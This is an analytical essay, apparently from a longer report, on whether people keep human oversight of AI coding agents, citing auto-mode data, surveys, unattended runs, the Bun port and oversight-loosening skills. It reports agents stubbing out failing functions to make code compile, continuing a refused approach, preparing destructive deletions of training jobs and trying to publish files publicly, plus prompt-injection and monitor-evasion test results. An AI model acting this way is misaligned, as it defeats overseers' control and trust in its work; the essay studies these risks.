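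Users who still saw prompts approved 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work, thirteen times the rate for single commands. A plan concerns what users want, which they know better than anyone, but they often find a single command as obscure as Lee did. The difference in rejection rates supports Lee's view that people will keep control of higher-level decisions even when they stop caring about the steps. However, users may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, so the 39% does not show that they would notice a dangerous one.

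These figures are strong evidence that people will give up approving individual actions. Claude Code is widely used, and its users switched off a cautious default. They knew what they were switching off, since an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that they now use it for an average of 20 hours a week. The figures are weaker evidence about dangerous actions, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in a sandbox, where Lee would have thought prompts unnecessary.

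### How many dangerous commands people catch

A careful user would approve nearly every prompt if nearly every prompt were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably are. A 97% approval rate therefore does not prove that users are careless. A better test is how they respond to the rare dangerous prompt.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

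The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
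| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the second model and the user to allow each command would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands in this experiment, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers' approval added very little protection because they caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode had missed.

The testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. Anthropic says a developer can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. If the testers' decline carries over to ordinary work, requiring approval for more actions could make users less likely to notice a dangerous one.

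One reason to be cautious about these numbers is that Anthropic sells the product, wanted to change its default and designed the comparison. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a checker could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, but it would be useless. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

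An experiment with no apparent connection to Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When participants could set rules in advance, they set most of them to "ask", which left the decisions to be made during the day. Participants then explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They wanted to approve actions themselves, as people who predicted refusal had expected, but doing so gave them little control over the agent.

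Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how serious any harm was, and also for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting records from a live database. Actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that scored 7 or higher for harm occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

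This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto mode sessions in 1,000, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be 6.3 in 100,000 with manual approval and 7.2 in 100,000 with auto mode, which would reverse the result. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates needed to check this. A model graded the sessions, and Anthropic's description doesn't mention anyone checking the grades.

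Both comparisons are still relevant to the argument that an AI system's goals don't matter if humans approve its actions. In the experiment, the danger was obvious and testers had to answer before work could continue, yet about six in seven approved the action.

### When the default changed

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user or the team's administrator had chosen otherwise. Users who had set a different default themselves might see one message asking whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode was already the default inside Anthropic. The company also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the second model needs.

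Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, still had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and it planned to make auto mode the default for these customers too within about a month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends the change well beyond programming. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organizations switched, which suggests that at least some organizations had not yet switched.

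Garner Health had already made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and Gusto had adopted it because constant prompts were driving its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. For Gusto's engineers, auto mode was in one respect stricter, since a machine now checked commands that nobody had been checking. It would also be stricter for the quarter of sessions that used to start with permissions bypassed, if their users accepted the new default.

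OpenAI's Codex has a comparable setting called Auto-review, in which another agent decides whether to approve requests, and a Full Access mode that skips this review. Salerno and colleagues report that Codex and GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also let users approve an action once, for the rest of the session, or for longer. They cite Michael and Roesner, who compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and letting a language model decide. Anthropic is therefore not the only company that lets a model approve actions, although offering this as an option is a smaller step than making it the default.

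A test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, gives some idea of how much a reviewing model helps against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in material it will read, such as a web page. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts on each Claude model succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% on average succeeded when the same models ran with permissions bypassed, so the result is weak evidence of auto mode's own effect. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. That comparison predates a newer version of Auto-review, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

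Outside researchers at Apollo Research also reported getting past auto mode, and 7% of their test attacks succeeded after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic designed the comparison to test whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and a 7% failure rate against deliberate attacks may well meet that standard. That standard is much lower than the one in the original safety argument, in which people reject every harmful action.

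High use of auto mode after 14 August will be weak evidence of what users prefer, because a new subscriber may never have seen an approval prompt and may not know there is another setting. But Anthropic's decision to change the default is evidence against the prediction that builders would insist on human approval, especially since the company has built its reputation on safety.

### Developers who read the code but not the commands

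Two surveys from 2026 cover developers' own accounts of their habits and don't rely on Anthropic's data. For one of them, Wu and colleagues collected 203 responses in August and September through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. The developers lived in 25 countries, though most were in the United States, and 79% frequently used Claude Code.

The survey separated code review from action approval. Code review means reading what the agent has written, usually after it has finished. Action approval means deciding whether the agent may do something now, such as run a command or open a file. An agent that reads a file of passwords while fixing a bug may leave no trace in the finished code, so even an excellent review could miss it.

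About half of the developers (105 of 202) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other 97 developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share of all developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools.

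Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show which came first, and developers may well have learned about the risks after forming the habit.

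Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of code changes, less often approved actions without scrutiny in four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a three-hour deadline he would read nothing, test whether the result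 worked, and ship it.

People often overstate how carefully they read things, so the 47.7% figure is probably too high. But 61.7% of developers in the survey said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information, and 56.1% said it of full administrative control of a computer. Only 23.4% ruled out letting an agent delete files. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

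In these answers, people predicted what they themselves would refuse to let an agent do. Many may turn out to be right, because a user can decide once, in advance, when they aren't tired or in a hurry, to keep an agent away from personal data. That protection doesn't depend on noticing one bad prompt among hundreds. Some interviewees had never given an agent sensitive material.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user refused. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach avoided what he had refused. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents are designed to look for alternatives, and that users who reject one action have no good way to reject the whole approach.

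Neither group of respondents was a random sample. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, harmless command without much thought can be sensible, and they describe quick approval as a habit without calling it a mistake.

### Has review before deployment held?

Lee had already stopped approving common commands when he made his prediction, so the evidence about prompts doesn't count against it. He expected the important check to happen later, when people review finished work before using it. He also thought agents would strengthen this check, since programmers who no longer had to write routine code could spend more time on it.

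*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one company through such a change. The company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses, gave its developers unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the main version. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

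The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, by its own labels, about 90% of pull requests came from AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which the researchers counted as substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Near the end of the period, the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, without requiring a human reviewer.

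The amount of human review increased, though the percentages don't show it. The figures below are for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming that 89% and 39% were the shares at that time.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | about 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

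People at this company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, so they had hardly lost interest in reviewing. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes this gap, in which agents' work grows faster than people's capacity to check it.

Much of the added human review was also cursory. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these changes and found nothing to comment on. But in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reading agents' code line by line could not keep up with the amount produced, and half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

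He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures would miss many defects and code that becomes hard to maintain, and the researchers say they can't rule out such problems. A company that reduces human review and sees no immediate damage has little reason to restore it, even if damage will appear later.

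At this company, Lee was wrong to expect that agents would lead to more rigorous human review. He was more confident that competition would not force organizations to abandon human review altogether, and so far that has held, because people still looked at about two thirds of the changes. These figures come from a single firm that was unusually keen on AI, so they may show how far the shift can go more than how far it has gone elsewhere.

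Lee was also most confident about industries such as finance, health care and aviation, where a bad decision can bring lawsuits or end careers. He had said that a video game startup might skip code review while a hospital system might require months of it. A maker of customer-support software lies somewhere between the two. He thought speed mattered less in high-stakes industries because carrying out a decision often takes far longer than reviewing it. If a company spends one month reviewing the plans for a factory and eighteen months building it, dropping the review saves about 5% of the time. Gwern's formula therefore implies that the pressure to drop it is weak. Software has no such building phase, so review may be the only thing delaying a finished change.

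The surveys offer only indirect evidence about high-stakes work. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and 65% wanted agents to check with them before altering critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. But 65 of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

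## Agents left to run with no one watching

During an unattended run, no one is watching the agent, so a mistake can continue until somebody comes back. These runs usually rely on auto-approve, because an agent that needs approval at 2 a.m. will do nothing until morning. But a developer who turns on auto-approve may still be at the screen, ready to interrupt, so auto-approve alone counts only against the prediction that people would approve each action. Unattended runs also count against the weaker prediction that people would stay close enough to stop the agent.

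### What keeps an agent going

Most agents eventually stop to ask a question or report that they have finished. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, explains how to keep one working for days. He wanted a program that predicts statistical patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. He worked out a plan with Claude, then started the agent on a computing cluster, in a session that keeps running after the user disconnects. He sometimes checked the agent's progress on his phone while queuing for coffee.

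The agent kept notes on what it had tried so that later sessions would not repeat failed approaches. For agents that quit too early, Mishra-Sharma recommends a "Ralph loop", which prompts the agent to continue whenever it claims to have finished and asks whether it is really done. His example repeats until the agent reports that it has met its accuracy target, up to a maximum of 20 times.

The agent measured its progress by comparing its results with those of an established program. This replaced part of a supervisor's work, but only for the cases the agent chose to test. For a while it tested only one set of parameter values, and it spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. After a few days its results were within 1% of the established program's, though Mishra-Sharma doesn't consider the new program ready for production use.

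He adds that leaving agents idle overnight now feels wasteful. Gwern's argument about human delay applies especially strongly here, because a reviewer who sleeps for eight hours holds up the work far longer than one who takes ten seconds to click.

When an agent runs on a schedule, nobody has to be present even at the start. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes tasks that a user sets up once to run hourly, nightly or weekly on Anthropic's computers. In one example, the agent takes the top bug from a tracking tool at 2 a.m. every night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. A routine has stored access to the user's code and connected services, so nobody needs to log in. According to Anthropic's documentation, there are no approval prompts during a run. A person can still reject the draft in the morning, but anything the agent did through a connected service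 overnight has already happened.

### How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic's February 2026 study also measured the length of Claude Code's turns. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

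The median suggests that people usually stay close to their agents, as predicted, because a user who looks away during a typical turn misses less than a minute of work. The longest turns show how much freedom some users will give their agents. These turns are rare, but a single 45-minute turn contains as much working time as sixty 45-second turns.

Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without the jumps it would expect at each new model release if better models were the only cause. It suggests that heavy users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. If so, turns had been short partly because people were cautious, and they were becoming less so.

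The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggested that this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reported that turn lengths rebounded when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* gives later figures, based on Claude Code use up to about late April 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length was 94 minutes and the 99th was 27 minutes. The median was one minute, which is the shortest length Jellyfish can record because its formula adds a minute to every turn. The two companies studied different users and measured turns differently, so the rise from 45 to 94 minutes doesn't show that the longest turns doubled.

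Jellyfish also estimated how much of each turn a person was active for. In 83% of the longest turns, the person was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. This comes closer to measuring unattended work, but it would count a user who watched for an hour without typing as inactive. The agent may also have done little during a long turn. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another only checked something every ten minutes.

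*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of how three customers use the setting, reports that by August 2026 Claude was working nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the old default. Much of that increase could come from removing prompts, whether or not users stop watching.

All these figures probably miss many unattended runs. Anthropic measured turn lengths only in interactive sessions, which would exclude a routine that starts at 2 a.m.

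### One engineer and 64 agents

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun shows what a person can still check when agents do months of work in days. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript software, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its command-line program gets more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes replacing 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig with Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun.

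The port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which he read and agents reviewed. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

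He ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which agents worked through a list of tasks. One agent wrote the code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, so they would be less likely to accept its justification. Another agent then applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

On 6 May, the agents made 960 commits, or saved sets of changes, between midnight and 6 a.m., about one every 22 seconds, which was too fast for anyone to have approved their actions individually. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that they worked on compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while Sumner and his team got some sleep.

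Sumner did supervise the work for most of the 11 days. He read the workflows' output and changed the instructions when he found problems. Some agents, given the goal of getting the code to compile, replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

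Before merging the new code, he confirmed that Bun's tests were running and that none had been skipped. The suite makes more than a million checks on some platforms, and all of it passed. He also tried commands himself, checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the old and new versions, and compared much of the code side by side.

He did not claim to have read all of it. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them at one line per second would have taken 280 hours, longer than the whole port. For most of the code, he relied on the tests and the reviewing agents.

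These checks missed some mistakes. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and broke because of it. The team has since fixed them all. One arose because Rust removes a certain kind of check from finished programs, along with any code inside it. When translating the code, the agents had put a necessary step inside such a check, so the step worked in test versions but was missing from the released one. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that remained in the old one.

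Sumner merged the port on 14 May but did not yet feel confident enough to release it as a new version of Bun. Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account.

The port is strong evidence that an experienced engineer will let agents do a whole project without approving their steps, even when many people depend on the software. It's weaker evidence that people will leave the important decisions to agents, because Sumner chose the method, decided when to merge and could have thrown the work away at any time before then. He also works for the company whose model he used, and had an unusually good way to test the result. Gergely thinks a similar project would need an equally thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who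 knows the code very well.

### Overnight work and personal agents

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents work overnight on the software behind its driving system. According to Vorwerck, an agent can study cases that the system failed to detect, propose a change, run experiments and use the results to decide what to try next. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, started one agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. During the day he often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to.

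Nuro's agents work to improve a score, and people review their pull requests in the morning. The prediction that people would check the results has therefore held there so far, even in work that could affect road safety. The company had also thought it too dangerous to skip permission checks altogether. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had begun building a similar system, in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

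Some users also take back control for particular kinds of work. Zhou has Claude review colleagues' code, but he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Vorwerck's examples are customers who chose auto mode and whom Anthropic chose to feature, so they are probably among its more satisfied users. Even so, these users wanted to approve actions themselves when a mistake could embarrass them or cause serious damage.

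Anthropic's February study looked more broadly at agents that other companies had built on its models. Of nearly a million actions, about 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and about 27% did not. The 73% is an upper limit, like Anthropic's other estimates of human involvement, but a person may also have reviewed the results later, where Anthropic couldn't observe it.

The tasks with the most autonomy included checking whether computer systems were working, watching email for urgent messages and sending meeting reminders. Anthropic's model rated these low-risk. It also gave cryptocurrency trading a high autonomy score, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Only 0.8% of all actions seemed irreversible.

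In early 2026, personal agents began running in a similar way on people's own computers and accounts. One of them, OpenClaw, has a "heartbeat" that starts a turn at regular intervals without a message from the owner, so the agent can bring up anything that needs attention. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. At the 30-minute setting, the heartbeat starts 48 turns a day, including 16 while the owner is asleep, assuming eight hours of sleep.

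The heartbeat is on by default, so it mainly shows what OpenClaw's makers consider acceptable. It may also give the agent very little autonomy, if the agent only reads a list and reports what is due. The risk depends on which accounts the owner has connected and what the agent may do with them.

### Instructions not to ask

An agent with no permission prompts may still stop to ask a question, unless its instructions discourage this. Many of these instructions come from skills, which are reusable packages of text that an agent loads when a task needs them. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) studied about 1.53 million different English-language skills from public code repositories on GitHub.

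They divided each skill into short units such as sentences, bullet points and lines of code, then searched for 36 patterns of wording about oversight, which produced 1.37 million candidates. Some only mentioned oversight, and similar words could have opposite effects, as in "push without confirmation" and "never push without confirmation". Sanko therefore labelled or reviewed 2,097 units, and a language model acted as a second coder for 1,000 of them. The researchers used these labels to train a program that classified the rest.

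An estimated 5.8% of the skills, about 88,000, contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight, and an estimated 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it. In the hand-labelled sample, which was weighted to represent the range of wording in the candidates, 13.3% of units loosened oversight and 36.4% tightened it. About 70% of the loosening instructions applied in all circumstances, rather than only in particular ones such as a test environment.

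The two kinds of instruction tended to concern different things:

| Subject | Example of loosening | Share of loosening instructions | Share of tightening instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission flags | Add "--yes" to a command | 33.9% | 2.4% |
| Confirmation | Proceed without asking the user | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping | Keep going until the work is done | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards | Skip the checks before saving code | 7.1% | 13.8% |
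| Consequential actions | Feel free to publish changes | 3.0% | 20.2% |

Combining these shares with the overall rates shows that instructions to get confirmation were between four and five times as common as instructions to proceed without it, and instructions to keep going were almost six times as common as instructions to stop. Authors often wanted a say in what the agent did, but they rarely told it to stop working. The second ratio is rough because the search terms included phrases such as "do not stop", and some of these instructions only told the agent to continue after a failed test.

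Skills that could do more damage because they ran shell commands, installed software or used administrator privileges had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing an instruction that loosened oversight, compared with other skills that had similar amounts of oversight language. They were no more likely to contain one that tightened it. Skills that changed shared code were an exception, with twice the odds of containing a tightening instruction, often a rule against publishing changes without approval.

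A few authors had a large influence. About 1% of the different loosening instructions, 960 in all, accounted for half of all appearances of such instructions. People who edited a copied skill left its oversight instructions unchanged about 93% of the time. An author may have written "don't ask" for a harmless task on a test machine, and somebody who copied the skill may be using it on a live system without having read that line.

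Existing security scanners are unlikely to warn users about instructions that loosen an agent's safeguards. Sanko and Tian tested two scanners, and the better one caught 46% of these instructions when it used a language model. Both also often flagged instructions that protected the user, such as a ban on automatic approval.

The search probably missed most oversight instructions. From a separate sample, Sanko and Tian estimated that it found about 32% of those that loosened oversight and 16% of those that tightened it, though with wide margins of error. The headline figures therefore probably understate how common both kinds are, and instructions that tighten oversight may outnumber those that loosen it by more than the figures show. The study also measured only what skills contain, and agents may not follow them.

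The study offers mixed evidence about refusal. Skill authors asked for more oversight much more often than for less, as people who predicted refusal would have expected. But they asked for less in tens of thousands of skills, and many of those skills' users may never have decided to give up that control.

### When agents put work at risk

About two minutes after Sumner set his agents to work on all of Bun's files, they began to interfere with each other. One agent ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then one ran a command that can permanently discard them. Because the agents shared the same files, any of them could erase the others' work.

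Sumner banned those commands and any other version-control command that did not save a specific file. He divided the work among four separate copies of the code, then restarted the agents with more of them working at once. He took away a few dangerous actions but did not go back to approving the rest.

Written rules were not always enough. Some of Bun's tests used gigabytes of disk space or started about 10,000 processes. He had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power they could use, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

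In a more serious case at Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialized chips. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the commands before they ran. In another session, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which auto mode also blocked.

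Anthropic kept auto mode as its internal default and has continued to strengthen the checks. The second model now gets information on whether a project has unsaved changes before it decides whether to allow a command that could discard them, and it checks whether an upload's destination is public or private.

Neither Sumner nor Anthropic reports any lasting loss of data from these episodes, so the episodes cannot show how people would respond to a disaster. Both accounts also come from people with a stake in Claude's success. But the risk in each case was obvious, and those responsible could easily have required a person to approve more of the agents' actions. Instead, they blocked particular actions and let the agents keep working.

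## AI systems doing the work of building AI

Some of Anthropic's agents work on the computers that train its models, which allowed one of them to put training jobs at risk. A firm refusal to let AI build AI would have kept agents away from such work. People who wanted that refusal hoped it would keep AI systems from becoming too advanced for humans to review.

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends partly on how it is defined. In the broad sense, it starts when AI systems do some of the work on their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that could design and develop its successor with no human help, and the company adds, "We are not there yet". A laboratory using the narrower definition can therefore truthfully deny that it has recursive self-improvement while its models write most of its software.

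### Recommendations that sound like forecasts

In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told the MIT Technology Review that people should rule out recursive self-improvement. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder has a simple solution* (2023), he said that nobody would want to "let your little AI go off and update its own code" without oversight. He suggested this kind of self-improvement might need a license, as handling anthrax or nuclear materials does.

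Suleyman was making a recommendation, although his first remark sounds like a forecast of what people will want. A license makes sense only for something that somebody would otherwise do, and Fortune (2023) presented the limit as a first step for regulators and developers to take.

Mustafa Suleyman predicted that someone would experiment with self-improving AI if enough people were able to. He told Marketplace in 2023 that only about 20 organizations could then train really powerful models, but that if 200 million people could do so within a decade, "somebody is going to take that risk." A London Review of Books review of his book *The Coming Wave* summarizes a similar argument, that tools that work almost completely on their own would be so profitable that if anyone can build them, someone will.

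In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Suleyman said he saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement would require developers to slow down. He stood by his forecast of about a decade, which he meant loosely as "medium term", but said the danger might come sooner if developers designed models to operate autonomously or retrain themselves.

Inflection AI, the company he ran at the time, was working on neither capability. He explained that its product, a personal chatbot, could succeed without them, so the company gave up little by refusing. He had also seen how hard it is to impose restraint on a company that doesn't want it. "Naturally, power doesn't want that", he said of outside oversight, which he had spent years trying to establish at DeepMind. An ethics board that took two years to set up collapsed within a week amid protests over one of its members.

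By December 2025 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division. Shehadi reports in *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* that he warned about systems that improve themselves, set their own goals and act with complete autonomy. He thought people could not control such a system, and spoke of it as something developers were already designing. In a Bloomberg interview the same month, which Movistar Plus+ (2025) reproduces in part, he said of Microsoft, "We're going to continue to be careful". He was forecasting restraint, but only for one company and too vaguely to test.

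Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that the way to avoid "runaway AI" was to start with uses in which humans are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge, according to Business Insider. He didn't say how long this first stage should last.

Two groups of researchers had proposed more general rules. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference in California, called for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve themselves recursively. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing declared that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

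None of these people predicted that laboratories would hold back voluntarily. But relying on such rules for safety means assuming that laboratories will follow them, and what laboratories do can show that assumption to be false. The Beijing statement is the easiest to compare with practice because it specifies that people must approve and assist.

### Who writes the code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. By early 2026 the company put the share at half.

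Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure counts only lines that reached production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when throwaway scripts and experiments are included. The production figure may understate Claude's share, because the company's method of attributing code has gaps and automatic tools generated some of the other lines.

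Neither company's figure isolates the code that trains models. Anthropic's covers its whole codebase, which includes ordinary product software such as the chatbot's website. A model contributes to its successor when it writes or repairs the software that does the training. Editing code doesn't directly change the model itself, because its abilities depend mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

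In one example Anthropic gives, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs until it found the one responsible, then confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two or three days.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. So the 80% is mostly code that Anthropic would not otherwise have had, and it doesn't show that engineers gave up four fifths of their former work. Some did stop writing code, including one employee who reported having written none for about five months.

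More lines of code do not mean equally faster research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated the effect with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on code, and they now produce *M* times as much of it, their overall output rises by a factor of

*M*^*β*

For people who spend half their time on code and produce eight times as much of it, the estimated gain is about 2.8-fold. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, a related formula gives between 2.3 and 2.7. METR notes that the true effect could be larger, since these estimates assume that AI helps only with code. It could also be smaller, because AI may write longer programs to do the same job. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the typical answer was a fourfold gain, which the company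 considers somewhat too high.

Anyone who predicted that people would not let AI write the software behind AI would have been wrong. The companies that allowed it have a lot to lose from faulty code, and they measure and publicize the result.

### Who reads it before it goes in

In principle, people lose no control by letting AI write code, as long as someone reads each change and can reject it. Anthropic describes its engineers as "directing and reviewing, rather than typing", but does not say what share of changes a person reads before they are merged.

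The company does say that human review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that many changes still have to wait for a person to review them. This is little evidence of how carefully people read the changes. By the arithmetic above, a typical engineer now merges more than six times as many lines from Claude per day as the engineer merged per day in total in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to read all of those lines as closely as they would have read their own.

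An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before Anthropic merges them. When Anthropic ran it on past changes, the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website, all of which skilled engineers had let through. However, the reviewer comes from the same family of models that writes most of the code. If those models share a blind spot, the reviewer may accept the mistakes that the writer is most likely to make.

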